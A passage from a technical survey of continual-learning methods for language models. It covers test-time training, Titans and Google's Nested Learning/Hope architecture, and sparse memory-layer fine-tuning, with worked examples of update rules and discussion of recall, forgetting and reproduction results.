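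Tandon and colleagues attribute this to compression, which discards details that seem irrelevant, and a needle is irrelevant to its surroundings by design. But Saka's experiments with dynamic evaluation suggest that relevant details disappear too. On eight benchmarks, including ones with questions about legal cases and contracts, Saka cut documents down to fit the window, and the models lost between 6 and 50 points. Updating the weights on the whole document beforehand recovered none of those points. Saka concludes that the weights pick up a document's style and vocabulary. This would explain how the average loss can match that of full attention while recall collapses, since most tokens in a book depend more on its subject and style than on any single fact in it.

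Updates of this kind might therefore teach the transcript assistant how the editor likes sentences to read, but not the new name of a guest's company.

Other designs have done better at recall. *Rethinking Expressivity and Efficiency in Test-Time Training* (2026) reports a variant with up to 1.3 billion weights that finds the passkey more than 90% of the time in texts eight times as long as those it trained on. *Reinforced Fast Weights via Next-Sequence Prediction* (2026) attributes poor recall to unstable updates or to training that rewards predicting the next token and puts too little emphasis on what comes much later. So the failure may come from particular training methods rather than from storing a text in weights.

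### The cost of training such a model

The weights W_(i−1) in the outer loop's loss are the result of gradient steps, so training has to compute gradients of gradients. Standard software is much less efficient at this than at ordinary training, and the fast attention code that Tandon and colleagues would otherwise have used does not support it. TTT-E2E still trained 1.2 times as fast as full attention at 128K tokens, but it was 3.4 times slower at 8K. Developers do most of their pretraining on short texts, so the slowdown at 8K matters more. Tandon and colleagues call training time a significant limitation.

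Tandon and colleagues propose starting from an ordinary pretrained model and adding the outer loop only at the end, but they leave this for later work. Feng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *In-Place Test-Time Training*, did something similar with a different update rule. They took the already trained Qwen3-4B and made the last weight matrix in its MLPs adjustable during reading, but left the attention layers as they were. After further training that took comparatively little compute, the model outperformed the comparison models on texts of up to 128,000 tokens.

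### Key-value binding and recurrent networks

Earlier work on long texts trained on a different loss. In attention, each token produces a key, a value and a query. The model stores the keys and values, and a later query retrieves a blend of the values whose keys resemble it. In 2024, Yu Sun and colleagues replaced this store with a small network inside the layer, which learns during reading to output each value when given its key. They called the result a TTT layer, and later papers call its objective key-value binding:

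loss = ‖g(k_t; W) − v_t‖²

Here g is the small network, W its weights, and k_t and v_t the key and value of token t. In the simplest case, g multiplies the key by a single number W, which starts at 0. For a key of 2 and a value of 6, the loss is 36 and its slope is −24. One step with a learning rate of 0.1 moves W to 2.4, so the network outputs 4.8 for the key 2. Storing a second pair, key 1 with value −1, moves W to 1.72, which lowers the output for the key 2 to 3.44. Real layers have far more weights, but they also have to store a whole text in a fixed amount of space.

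This makes a TTT layer a kind of recurrent network. Its fixed-size summary, or hidden state, is W, and its update rule is a gradient step. If g is linear, the layer is mathematically the same as DeltaNet, an existing recurrent network. Tandon and colleagues describe their model as a recurrent network with one very large layer. In the version with 760 million weights, the hidden state has 88 million.

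In key-value binding, each layer has its own loss, which doesn't directly measure how well the model predicts text. TTT-E2E replaces these losses with a single next-token loss at the top of the network. In a model with 760 million weights, the switch lowered the loss from 2.819 to 2.806. A model with only a sliding window had a loss of 2.827.

Liu, Elflein and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Training with KV Binding Is Secretly Linear Attention*, doubt that such layers memorize keys and values. They retrained a language model with the sign of the inner gradient flipped, so that each step worsened the match between keys and values. If the layer worked by storing the pairs, this should have ruined the model's predictions. Instead, its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, improved slightly, from 16.43 to 16.19. Using keys in place of queries did no harm either. In the original model,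 more gradient steps fitted the pairs better but made the predictions worse.

Their explanation is algebraic. Unrolling the gradient steps gives

output = q̂ · (S_0 + Σ k̂_i^T v̂_i)

where q̂, k̂_i and v̂_i are transformed versions of the query, keys and values, and S_0 is the starting state. This is a form of linear attention, a cheaper relative of ordinary attention that sums up the past in one matrix. Flipping the gradient only changes the sign of v̂_i, and the rest of the network can learn to compensate. On this account, the gradient steps in a TTT layer are one more way of computing over the context. The argument leaves out TTT-E2E, whose inner loss is the same next-token loss that the experimenters use to judge the model.

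### Do temporary updates count as continual learning?

Tandon and colleagues treat reading a long text as a continual learning problem. They point to two features of human learning that research on continual learning usually leaves out. Each person learns within their own life, whereas a chatbot retrained every hour is still the same for every user. People also don't have separate training and testing phases. A commute to work, for example, is both a test, because arriving matters, and practice for the next commute. TTT-E2E has both features because it adapts to one particular text and learns from the same tokens it has to predict.

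*Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025), which also introduces the Hope architecture, classifies test-time training as "parametric in-context learning". Test-time training stores the context in parameters instead of a list of past tokens, but what it learns is lost when the context is removed. *Delayed Supervision for Test-Time Language Models* (2026) likewise distinguishes a memory that belongs to one sequence from the slow pretrained weights, which stay fixed.

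Behrouz and colleagues are right about the models in these experiments. TTT-E2E starts each new document from the same initial weights, W_0, so it would lose any corrections from earlier documents.

But the update rule would work without the reset. The updated MLPs stay the same size as the input grows, unlike the store that full attention needs. Tandon and colleagues remark that "humans do not constantly reset their minds", and they cite work on a robot controller that improved much more when it kept adapting without resets. Resets make more sense for ARC, where one puzzle's rule doesn't help with the next. The editor's corrections build on each other, so a program that discarded them every week would lose most of their value.

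### What it would take to keep the updates

If the assistant reads 30,000 tokens of transcripts and corrections a week, it would read 780,000 tokens in six months. That would mean about 760 updates of the TTT-E2E kind, six times as many as the outer loop ever trained for. The fixed MLP would protect some of the model's original knowledge, but nothing comparable would protect the first month's corrections from the sixth month's updates.

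TTT-E2E also trains on its own output. Once it has written 1K tokens, it takes a gradient step on them, just as it does on text it has read. Tandon and colleagues tested this with 8K tokens of output and found no problems. Luo, Li and Ghanem (2026), in *Self-Generated Feedback Destabilizes Test-Time Training*, tested much longer outputs. Their models read 8K tokens of a book and then wrote until the stream reached 128K. At intervals, the researchers measured the loss on later passages from the same book. They compared models that kept the updates from their own writing with models that wrote in the same way but discarded those updates.

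Keeping the updates raised the loss by 3.01 in a 125-million-weight model, by 6.00 at 760 million and by 0.40 at 3 billion. A rise of 3 means the model gives the correct token about a twentieth of the probability it gave before. The damage built up gradually, and little of it was visible after 8K tokens of output. The smallest model eventually produced almost nothing but repetition.

Most of the damage came from the loop, in which each update changes the text that the next update learns from. When an unchanged copy of the model wrote the text and a second copy learned from it, more than 98% of the damage disappeared at the two smaller model sizes. Keeping the updates learned from human-written text lowered the loss slightly, by 0.034.

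Luo, Li and Ghanem tried several remedies. Resetting the weights every eight batches removed 94% of the damage, but it also removed more than half of the benefit of learning from real text. Replacing 33 of the 105 generated batches with human text left about 6% of the harm when the replacements were evenly spaced, and about 60% when they were in clumps. Another remedy, which they call Settlement, tests each update on a separate passage of human text and keeps it only if the loss there does not rise. On generated streams it accepted 22 of 936 updates from the smallest model and removed nearly all the damage. On a stream of human text it accepted 89 of 113.

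When the program has a record of who wrote each part of the text, it can exclude the model's own output from training, and this worked slightly better than Settlement. An editing assistant could often do this, since the software can identify which words the editor typed. But the model would then have only the editor's forty corrections a week to learn from.

The experiments also measure whether a model still predicts books well, not whether it remembers what it read. Saka tested memory more directly by training a model on sentences that stated facts until it had absorbed them. When asked in a chat, the model recalled 30% of the facts, compared with 80% when they were in its context. Its score on a test of school mathematics fell by 36 to 38 points. Next-token training on a correction may therefore be a poor way to store it, even with the resets switched off.

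Other researchers keep the updates for the length of one task. In *No Time Like the Present*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) update an adapter while an AI agent works through a long job, and give less weight to phrases it has already trained on to keep it from repeating itself. This raised success rates by up to 5.0 points on simulated household tasks and 4.9 on a set of software bugs, at 1.9 times the cost of running the agent without updates. The gains came mostly where the model could already do the work but tended to lose track of the task, and Wang and colleagues think the method mainly preserves existing abilities rather than teaching new ones.

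*Self-Guided Test-Time Training for Long-Context LLMs* (2026) suggests that each conversation could keep its own small set of adapted weights, and identifies the delay before the model can answer as the biggest obstacle. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026) gives agents a stream of related tasks with no reset in between, and compares the gains from notes in the context with those from changes to the weights. It warns that an update that helps with one task can hurt others, as the shared adapter did on ARC.

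## Nested learning and the Hope architecture: parts of a network that learn at different speeds

TTT-E2E updates all its adjustable weights on one schedule, once per batch. In 2025, Google researchers proposed giving a network parts that update on different schedules. Some would adapt to the last few hundred tokens, and others would change slowly enough to keep important information from earlier. Their architecture, Hope, builds on a design they had published at the start of that year.

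### Titans: a memory with momentum and forgetting

Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni (2025), in *Titans*, gave a language model a long-term memory in the form of a small MLP. Each token the model reads changes the MLP's weights, using the same key-value binding loss as TTT layers. To the plain gradient step Titans adds momentum and forgetting:

S_t = η_t · S_(t−1) − θ_t · ∇ℓ(M_(t−1); x_t)

M_t = (1 − α_t) · M_(t−1) + S_t

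M_t is the memory's weights after token t, x_t is the token, and ∇ℓ is the gradient of the binding loss. Behrouz and colleagues call this gradient the token's surprise, because it is large when the memory's output for a key is far from the right value and zero when the memory has already stored the pair. S_t is the update, which includes a share η_t of the previous update, called momentum. The forgetting gate α_t sets how much of the memory to erase, from nothing at 0 to everything at 1. The model computes η_t, θ_t and α_t from each token, so it can learn to drop the momentum or clear the memory when the subject changes.

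Suppose the memory is a single number that starts at 0, with θ = 0.1, η = 0.5 and α = 0.1. The first token has key 1 and value 4, so the slope is −8 and the memory moves to 0.8. The second token has key 1 and value 0.8, which the memory already outputs, so its surprise is zero. The memory still moves to 1.12, because it keeps 90% of 0.8 and adds half of the previous update.

The argument for momentum is an analogy with human memory. A surprising event holds people's attention, so they also remember what happened just after it. The analogy is loose, because the carried-over term in the example pushes the memory further towards the first token's value and stores nothing about the second. But momentum helps in practice. Removing it raised the perplexity of a model that used only this memory from 27.01 to 28.98, and removing the forgetting gate raised it to 29.04.

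The full Titans models combine the memory with attention over a limited window. The variant that did best on long texts uses the current segment to retrieve information from the memory, then applies attention to the results and the segment together. In texts of 16K tokens, this variant found a hidden word 95.2% of the time. The memory without attention found it 80.6% of the time, and the earlier TTT layers never did. TTT-E2E failed a similar test once the hidden item left its window, so the Titans results are further evidence that weights can hold such details with suitable training. The largest Titans model had 760 million weights.

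Like TTT-E2E, Titans starts each new text from a learned initial state, so its updates are temporary.

### Ordering a model by update frequency

Google announced *Nested Learning* in November 2025, and Behrouz and colleagues released a longer version in December. *Nested Learning* claims that any neural network and the optimizer that trains it are the same kind of object. Both consist of learning problems nested inside one another, each with its own data, loss and speed.

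The paper measures a component's speed by its update frequency, the number of times it changes per data point. Components with the same frequency form a level, unless one must be computed before the other.

On this view, ordinary gradient descent with momentum already has two levels. The optimizer changes the weights using a running total of past gradients instead of the latest gradient alone. This total compresses the gradients as the weights compress the training text, and Behrouz and colleagues show that updating it is also a gradient step, on a small loss of its own. Developers normally discard the running total after pretraining, which loses the information it held about how the loss changes as the weights move. Behrouz and colleagues warn that resuming training without it can make the model worse at learning new things.

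The parts of a released Transformer update at only two speeds. Attention, its short-term memory, adapts at every token, and the paper gives it an update frequency of infinity. The MLPs, or feedforward layers, are its long-term memory and have a frequency of zero. No part updates at a speed in between, so what the model reads cannot pass from short-term into long-term memory. The paper compares this to anterograde amnesia, in which a patient keeps old memories but cannot form new ones. It also cites brain rhythms, which range from fast gamma waves at 30 to 150 cycles per second to slow waves below 8 cycles per second that help consolidate memories.

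Much of this describes existing methods in new terms. The paper uses "in-context learning" so broadly that pretraining counts as an example, with the whole training set as the context. The resulting designs can be useful even to readers who reject that usage, and the case for Nested Learning depends on whether those designs work.

### The continuum memory system

The first design fills the gap between the two speeds. A continuum memory system replaces the single MLP in a Transformer block with a chain of MLPs:

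y_t = MLP_k( … MLP_2(MLP_1(x_t)))

Each MLP has its own update interval, C tokens long. When the token count reaches a multiple of C, its weights change:

new weights = old weights − Σ (learning rate × gradient), summed over the last C tokens

They stay unchanged at all other tokens. The gradient comes from the loss on the model's task, which for a language model is next-token prediction. An ordinary Transformer is the special case with one MLP that never updates.

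Three MLPs that update every 512, 2,048 and 8,192 tokens would update 32, 8 and 2 times over a text of 16,384 tokens. If the editor's correction takes up 20 tokens, starting at token 300, only attention can use it until token 512. The fast MLP then learns from it, followed by the middle one at token 2,048 and the slow one at token 8,192. The correction makes up about 4% of the tokens used in the fast MLP's update and about 0.2% of those used in the slow one's. Over a long interval, gradients that point the same way add up, while one-off gradients tend to be outweighed, so the slow MLP mostly learns what recurs, such as a preference the editor shows every week.

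At 30,000 tokens a week, the assistant's fast MLP would update about 59 times a week and its slow MLP three or four times.

Behrouz and colleagues give two reasons why this should reduce forgetting. First, when new text overwrites knowledge in a fast MLP, the slower MLPs may still hold it, and every token passes through the whole chain. Second, the fast MLP may regain that knowledge. Backpropagation at the slowest level jointly sets the starting weights of all the MLPs, so knowledge that survives at that level can shape the weights from which the fast MLP next starts. The paper calls this a loop through time. Its experiments score whole models, however, so they cannot show whether a particular MLP lost a fact and then regained it.

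How long an update lasts depends on which of three variants a developer builds. In the nested variant, each MLP returns to its starting weights when its context ends, and the next slower level learns those starting weights. An assistant built this way would lose what its fast MLPs had learned from a transcript, except for whatever had already influenced a slower level. In the sequential variant, the MLPs form the chain described above, and the slowest level learns all their starting weights. The third variant runs the MLPs side by side and combines their outputs, for example as a weighted sum.

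The updates add less computation than one might expect because most tokens do not trigger one. The model can also process the tokens within an interval in parallel, since the weights do not change between them.

Behrouz and colleagues applied the same idea to an optimizer they built, M3, which has a fast momentum term and a slow one that updates only at intervals. M3 trained image classifiers to a lower loss than the standard optimizers AdamW and Muon, but it ran more slowly than Muon, and they expect it to have trouble with larger networks.

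### Self-modifying Titans and Hope

The second design changes Titans itself. In the original, the matrices that turn each token into a key and a value stay fixed as the model reads, even though the contents of the memory change.

Self-modifying Titans replaces those matrices with small memories that also learn during reading. One produces the keys, one the values, one the learning rate and one the share of the memory to retain. Together with the main memory, that makes five. Each also produces its own training target, by passing the token's value through itself. All five follow the same rule:

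M_t = M_(t−1) · (α_t I − η_t k_t k_tᵀ) − η_t ∇ℓ(M_(t−1); k_t, v̂_t)

I is the identity matrix, k_t is the key and v̂_t is the target the memory generates for itself. Here α_t is the share of the memory retained, so a value of 1 keeps everything, whereas in Titans it is the share forgotten. The term with k_t k_tᵀ removes some of what the memory already holds under this key before the gradient step writes something new. Without that correction, similar entries would accumulate because neighbouring tokens resemble one another.

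Hope passes each token first through self-modifying Titans, which has a complex learning rule and little capacity, and then through a continuum memory system, which has a simple rule and much more capacity. A variant called Hope-Attention replaces self-modifying Titans with ordinary attention.

Google's announcement, *Introducing Nested Learning* (Behrouz and Mirrokni, 2025), describes Hope as having "infinite, looped learning levels". The phrase refers to how Hope's memories generate their own targets. The continuum memories in the experiments had only a few levels.

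### Models trained from scratch

Behrouz and colleagues trained Hope and about ten other architectures at two sizes and averaged their accuracy on eight tests of common sense and word prediction:

| Model | 760M weights, 30B tokens | 1.3B weights, 100B tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 50.11 | 53.38 |
| Samba (attention plus a recurrent network) | 51.46 | 54.46 |
| Titans | 51.68 | 56.82 |
| Hope | 52.28 | 58.04 |

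Hope's lead over Titans doubled from 0.6 to 1.2 points between the two sizes, which is encouraging, but two sizes are too few to establish a trend. The tests consist of short questions about things a model learns in pretraining. Hope's higher scores mean that it is a better language model for its size, but they are little evidence of whether it can keep learning.

The continuum memory contributed modestly to these scores in the ablation, in which the researchers removed one component at a time. Without it, Hope's average accuracy fell from 58.1 to 57.3 and its perplexity rose from 12.24 to 13.04. Going back to a fixed matrix for the values lowered accuracy more, to 55.1. Fixing the query matrix improved perplexity slightly, to 12.19, but lowered accuracy to 57.4. This result is puzzling because the query matrix is already fixed in the paper's description of self-modifying Titans.

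Hope's clearest advantage over Transformers is in tracking a changing state. In one test, the model reads a string of zeros and ones and must say whether the number of ones is odd or even. Hope scored 100% both on strings of the lengths it had trained on and on longer ones. The Transformer scored 46.4% on the familiar lengths and 0% on the longer strings. The LSTM, a recurrent network from 1997, also scored 100%, but its training cannot run in parallel as Hope's can.

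### Recall, where Transformers still win

Hope compresses tokens instead of keeping every one in its window, as attention does. The Transformer beat Hope on all six tests of recalling details from a text given to the model. Some gaps were small, such as 22.0 to 21.2 on questions people had typed into a search engine. On FDA, which asks for details from documents about medical devices, the Transformer scored 67.3 and Hope 41.9. Hope scored highest among the models without attention, followed by Titans at 37.6.

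Needle tests show the same weakness when the model must remember more than one thing. Both versions of Hope found a single passkey in 16K tokens every time, compared with 79.8% for the Transformer. When the text held many keys and the model had to return the entry for one of them, the Transformer scored 61.4%, Hope-Attention 60.8% and Hope 14.8%. An assistant with a file of guests' names and employers would face this harder task. Hope-Attention scored close to the Transformer on nearly everything except the passkey, so the continuum memory neither harmed nor improved recall much.

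Hope did far better on BABILong, which scatters simple facts through a very long document and asks questions that require combining them. It kept its accuracy up to 10 million tokens, about thirteen times what the transcript assistant would read in six months, while Titans' accuracy declined quickly after 1 million. But the researchers had fine-tuned Hope on this kind of task, so it had learned which facts to keep. They note that small models, including Hope, can do much worse without fine-tuning. The large models in the comparison, such as GPT-4, were not fine-tuned for the task and failed at around 128,000 to 256,000 tokens.

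### Converted Llama models and learning in sequence

In the experiments closest to continual learning, Behrouz and colleagues converted existing Llama 3 models with 3 and 8 billion weights and trained them on another 15 billion tokens. If each MLP in the chain starts from the weights of a pretrained one and its learning rate is near zero, the converted model behaves like the original. A higher learning rate lets it adapt. The converted models kept their ordinary attention layers, so the experiments tested the continuum memory but not self-modifying Titans.

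In class-incremental learning, new categories arrive over time and the model must sort texts into all the categories it has seen so far. The researchers tested this on three collections of texts, covering 150 kinds of request to a digital assistant, 77 kinds of question to a bank, and 70 topics from Wikipedia. The converted model had the highest accuracy on all three, ahead of EWC, a method called InCA that adds a separate learner outside the model, and the same Llama model with the same further training but ordinary MLPs. The last comparison is the most useful because it rules out the extra training as the explanation.

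A second experiment tested translation into English from Manchu and Kalamang, two languages that Llama had barely learned in pretraining. When the models were given material on only one language, the ordinary Llama did reasonably well, and the converted versions matched or beat it. When they were given the two languages one after the other, the ordinary model's scores dropped so far that it was relying almost entirely on what it had learned in pretraining. Each added level of memory reduced this drop. With three added levels, the converted model nearly matched the ordinary model's score from learning each language separately.

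This is the best evidence for the central idea, because only the number of levels differed between the converted versions, but it comes from a sequence of just two tasks. Behrouz and colleagues describe the result as learning in context at several speeds. They report no test in which the model keeps its updated MLPs and starts a new session with an empty window, as an editor would need it to do on Monday morning.

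They also varied the speeds, testing the models on questions about fictional patient records, questions about research papers and a multiple-needle task. More levels helped on each test. Their advice on how slow the slowest MLP should be is harder to follow. They say that speeding it up lowers performance because the most persistent memory becomes less stable. Yet they recommend a setting of 2K over 512 because it needs less computation and performs almost as well, which suggests that the more frequent updates at 512 did slightly better.

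### How strong the comparisons are

Some of the baselines were easy to beat. EWC, which Behrouz and colleagues also tested on a Llama model, had barely helped Llama 3.1 8B in the experiments by Ning and colleagues. The class-incremental comparison leaves out replay, which works much better than EWC on language models, and a plain file of notes. The tests on long documents leave out Cartridges, a method that trains a compact memory for a given text. Behrouz and colleagues acknowledge that Cartridges sometimes does better than in-context learning, but say that Hope uses more memory and that the two methods' costs differ too much for a simple comparison.

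The Titans model in the table above is the version without attention. At 760 million weights, the *Titans* paper had already reported an average of 52.5 for the stronger versions, which use attention, slightly above Hope's 52.28. The two papers used different training text, so this does not show that Titans is better, but Hope's lead at that size depends on which version of Titans it is compared with.

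At least one set of scores seems to have been carried over from the earlier paper. The two papers report identical results for TTT layers at 760 million weights on every test, even though the later one describes a different mix of training text. Both also give the average of the eight scores as 47.3, when it is actually 49.4. TTT is still well behind Hope with the corrected average, but the models in the table may not all have had the same training.

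The largest Hope model trained from scratch also has only 1.3 billion weights, and all larger Hope models are conversions that lack half of the design. Many architectures have beaten Transformers at around a billion weights, but developers have kept attention, partly because of results on recall tests such as FDA.

### The debt to fast weights

Networks whose weights change while they read are an old idea. *Fast Weight Programming and Linear Transformers* (2026) describes a family of such systems in which one network, the programmer, has slowly trained weights and continually rewrites the "fast" weights of another, which serve as short-term memory. Jürgen Schmidhuber published a version in the early 1990s, followed in 1993 by a "self-referential" weight matrix that could modify itself. In 2022, Irie, Schlag and colleagues turned this into a practical system, with public code, in *A Modern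 Self-Referential Weight Matrix That Learns to Modify Itself*. Their matrix updates itself with the delta rule, which compares the stored value for a key with the new one and writes only the difference. Self-modifying Titans uses a close relative of that rule.

Nested Learning cites this work and compares Hope with the 2022 system on tests of state tracking, where the older system also scored 100%. Hope adds deeper memories, parallel training, and the combination with slower MLPs. Its continuum memory has the least precedent in fast-weight research, which mostly dealt with two speeds, and is the part that matters most for persistent updates.

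### Attempts to reproduce Titans and Hope

Google said in January 2025 that it intended to release the code for Titans soon. In October, Di Nepi, Siciliano and Silvestri still had to write their own version from the Titans paper for *Titans Revisited* (2025). They found that the paper did not specify several details, including the number of attention layers and whether predictions should use only the latest segment of the text.

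Their results were mixed. On a task of filling in missing words in news articles, Titans reached 5.51% accuracy and an ordinary Transformer using similar compute reached 5.58%. Removing the memory lowered Titans to 5.23%. On film recommendations, adding the memory raised one ranking score from 0.34 to 0.44, just below a standard recommender's score. The models processed segments of only 32 to 128 tokens, which put Titans at a disadvantage.

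In a test directly relevant to learning after release, Di Nepi and colleagues froze the rest of the trained model and kept updating only the memory, using news articles the model had not seen. The scores changed by no more than the fourth decimal place over fifty passes through the data, then slowly got worse. They suggest that the frozen layers still produce keys and values suited to the old memory, so those layers can make little use of the new contents. Titans was designed to remember a single text, so this result does not show that it fails at its intended task, but a persistent memory would have to pass this kind of test. Self-modifying Titans might do better because its keys and values adapt too, but nobody seems to have tried the same experiment on it.

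The independent developer smallhours19 states in *HOPE* that Hope has no official code or weights. Their own version has 30.6 million weights, reads raw bytes instead of tokens, and takes about seven hours to train on one graphics chip. Its three slower MLPs update every one, two and four segments of 512 bytes. After the model had read a hidden string once, predicting it again took 2.59 fewer bits per byte at a distance of 1,000 bytes and 2.10 fewer at 6,600, so the memory works at this size. To keep training stable, smallhours19 had to add several techniques that the original paper doesn't mention. The published results cover prediction and recall, but not learning tasks in sequence.

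*Nested Learning Reproduction*, by another developer, kmccleary3301, rebuilds the update rules and checks them with automated tests. By default, it does not pass gradients back through the updates the model makes while reading, which simplifies training but drops part of the meta-learning that the original relies on.

The stability problem has a mathematical explanation. Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VisionHOPE*, applied self-modifying Titans to images, using a simplified version in which each memory is a single matrix or row of numbers. They found that the rule as published made training unstable. In their version, each token multiplies the old memory by a factor, and if every quantity is a single number, that factor is

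α − η · (2k − v) · k

With α = 0.9, k = 1, v = −1 and a learning rate η of 0.1, the factor is 0.6 and the memory shrinks. With η = 1, the factor is −2.1, so the memory more than doubles in size and changes sign. Ten such steps in a row would enlarge it about 1,700-fold. In the real system, the memories also produce k, v, η and α, so a large memory can produce still larger steps. Peng and colleagues limit the learning rate at each token and prove that the memory then cannot grow this way. With that change, their model was competitive with other designs at classifying images and finding objects in them. The model starts afresh with every image, so these results provide no evidence about forgetting over longer periods.

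The terms have also spread to systems in which no weights change. *Hallucination Mitigation with Agentic AI, Nested Learning, and AI Sustainability* (2026) uses "continuum memory system" for two caches of earlier answers outside the model, which supplied the answer to 47.7% of requests. These results are not evidence about Hope.

### Forgetting as a result of limited capacity

Google's announcement presented Nested Learning as a way to "mitigate or even completely avoid" catastrophic forgetting. In the longer paper, Behrouz and colleagues are more careful, writing that forgetting is "not 'solved' in general". They explain it as a natural consequence of compression, since a network with limited capacity has to give up some old information to make room for new. Slower MLPs can postpone the loss and influence which information is lost first, but they fill up too. In six months the assistant's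 slow MLP would update about 95 times, and none of the sequential experiments shows how much it would still retain from the first month.

The process in the brain that inspired Hope has two stages. People stabilize new memories soon after an experience and then replay them during sleep. Hope imitates only the first stage. *Language Models Need Sleep* (2026) adds a version of the second, a consolidation phase between periods of reading in which the model trains on its own outputs. The 2026 paper compares the resulting model with plain Hope and tests it on learning two languages in sequence.

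## Memory layers and sparse memory fine-tuning: changing only a few stored slots

Hope updates some of its MLPs less often than others, but each update still changes a whole MLP. Researchers at Meta tried to limit forgetting by changing very few weights in each update. They used a memory layer, which has a large table of trainable slots and uses only a few of them for each token. A gradient step on the new name of a guest's company could then change the slots the model uses when that guest is mentioned, without changing those it uses for French grammar.

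The idea that sparse activity might protect a network from forgetting is older than sparse memory fine-tuning. In *Sparse Distributed Memory is a Continual Learner*, Bricken, Davies and colleagues modelled an MLP on a circuit in the brain, letting only its most active units respond to each input, and found that it was good at continual learning.

### From query to output

Each slot in a memory layer has a key and a value, both lists of numbers that pretraining sets. The layer takes the place of the MLP in a Transformer block. For each token it computes a query q from the token's representation x, and then:

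I = the k slots whose keys match q best

s = softmax(K_I · q)

y = s · V_I

output = (y ⊙ silu(xᵀW_1))ᵀ W_2

K_I and V_I are the keys and values of the chosen slots. Each match score is a dot product, and softmax turns the k scores into positive shares that add up to 1. The layer then averages the k values using those shares. The last line, the gating step, multiplies each number in the average by a quantity computed from the token (⊙ means number by number, and silu is a smooth on-off function), so the layer can suppress whatever doesn't fit the token.

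Suppose k is 2, the best two slots score 2 and 1, and their values are the single numbers 10 and 4. The shares are 0.73 and 0.27, so y is about 8.4. If a higher y would lower the loss, a gradient step raises both values, the first 2.7 times as much as the second. The step does not change the values of slots that the token did not read.

### Searching a million slots

In a table of 1,048,576 slots, comparing the query with every key would take over a million comparisons per token. Lample, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2019) avoided nearly all of them in *Large Memory Layers with Product Keys*. The slots can be pictured as a square grid, an image that *Ultra-Sparse Memory Network* (2024) uses to describe a later memory layer. Each of the 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns has a key of half the usual length. A slot's full key is its row's half-key followed by its column's, so the layer stores 2,048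 half-keys instead of over a million full keys.

The layer also splits the query in two and compares the first half with the rows and the second half with the columns. A slot's score is the sum of its row and column scores. To find the best two slots, the layer keeps the best two rows and the best two columns and checks the four slots where they cross. If the rows score 5 and 2 and the columns 4 and 3, the four slots score 9, 8, 6 and 5, and the layer picks the slots that score 9 and 8. No better slot can be missed, because any slot outside the best two rows scores lower than the two slots in its column that lie in those rows, and the same argument applies to columns.

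The work grows with √N + k², where N is the number of slots. With N = 1,048,576 and k = 32, it is equivalent to 2,048 full comparisons instead of one for every slot. Lample and colleagues also give the layer several heads. Each head has its own query and half-keys, but they all read from the same values. On news articles, their 12-block Transformer with one memory layer predicted text better than a 24-block Transformer without one, and ran about twice as fast.

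### Attention, experts and databases

Like attention, a memory layer matches queries to keys and averages values. Attention computes its keys and values from the text in the context window, but a memory layer stores them as weights, so changing them can update the model persistently.

A mixture-of-experts model replaces an MLP with several MLPs, called experts, and sends each token to only one or a few of them. This also adds weights without adding much computation. Lin and colleagues, who developed the Meta method, describe a memory layer as a mixture of experts with one tiny expert per slot. A typical mixture-of-experts model has only 10 to 100 experts, each much larger than a slot, so training even one of them on a new fact changes a large block of weights that other knowledge depends on.

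An external database stores text, so an editor can read, correct or delete its entries. A memory slot contains numbers that only the surrounding layers can use, and a single fact is spread over many slots. However, the model reads from its slots at every token, without a separate step for choosing what to search for.

### What memory layers add to an ordinary model

In *Memory Layers at Scale*, Berges, Oğuz and colleagues (2024) mainly wanted to store facts in pretraining with less computation. Their ordinary model with 1.3 billion weights scored 32.6 on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. With three memory layers sharing a million slots, it scored 42.9, while a mixture-of-experts model of similar total size scored 31.5. With 64 million slots, it scored 62.1, close to the 64.0 of Llama 2 7B, which took ten times as much computation to train.

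The benefit was smaller on other tasks. Adding memory to a base model of 8 billion weights raised scores on one programming test from 29.9 to 31.7 but lowered them on another from 44.2 to 42.2. Replacing more than about three MLPs with memory layers made the model worse, so it seems to need both.

A memory layer's speed depends mostly on how fast a chip can fetch scattered slots from its memory. Berges and colleagues wrote their own code for this, which fetched 3 terabytes a second, compared with less than 0.4 for the standard software. They still expected large-scale commercial use to need substantial engineering. They also hoped that sparse updates would one day allow continual learning, and several of them went on to work with Lin on it.

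### Ranking slots by TF-IDF

Reading only a few slots per token does not by itself prevent forgetting. The tokens in a batch can together read hundreds of thousands of slots, and some help with general tasks such as predicting syntax. When Lin and colleagues updated every slot a batch read, the model forgot more than necessary.

To find the slots specific to a batch, they borrowed TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency), a formula that search engines use to find the words that best characterize a document. A word scores highly if it is frequent in that document and rare in others. With slots in place of words and batches in place of documents, the formula is:

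score(i) = [c(i) / Σ_j c(j)] × ln[(|B| + 1) / (n_i + 1)]

Here c(i) is the number of times the batch reads slot i, and the sum is the batch's total number of reads. |B| is the number of background batches, and n_i is the number of those that read slot i at least once. Lin and colleagues used 1,000 random batches of web text as a sample of what the model sees in pretraining.

A slot that receives 0.5% of the new batch's reads and appears in 10 of the 1,000 background batches scores 0.005 × ln(1001/11), or about 0.023. One that receives 2% of the reads but appears in 900 background batches scores about 0.002. A slot that appears in all 1,000 scores zero, however often the new batch uses it.

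The program then takes a gradient step that changes only the values of the t highest-scoring slots. The other slots still contribute to the prediction, but they stay fixed, as do the keys and the rest of the network. Like elastic weight consolidation, this protects what older knowledge depends on, but it freezes weights completely instead of penalizing changes to them. It also works batch by batch, so nobody has to mark the boundaries between tasks.

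Freezing everything else also keeps memory lookups stable as training continues. Lin and colleagues used a single memory layer, and nothing below it changes, so the same passage always produces the same queries and the model reads the same slots. Later training can still overwrite a fact stored in those slots.

### A thousand trivia facts

The experiments used a model with 1.3 billion weights and 22 blocks, in which a table of a million slots replaced the MLP in the twelfth block. Each slot's value has 1,024 numbers, so the table adds about a billion weights. Four heads each read 32 slots per token. For comparison, Lin and colleagues applied full fine-tuning and LoRA to an ordinary model pretrained on the same data.

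In the first experiment, the models learned 1,000 facts from TriviaQA one after another. Each batch contained 64 paraphrases of one fact, and the program updated 500 slots at a time. Lin and colleagues measured forgetting by the models' F1 scores on NaturalQuestions, a separate set of factual questions. F1 measures the overlap between the model's answer and the correct one on a scale from 0 to 1.

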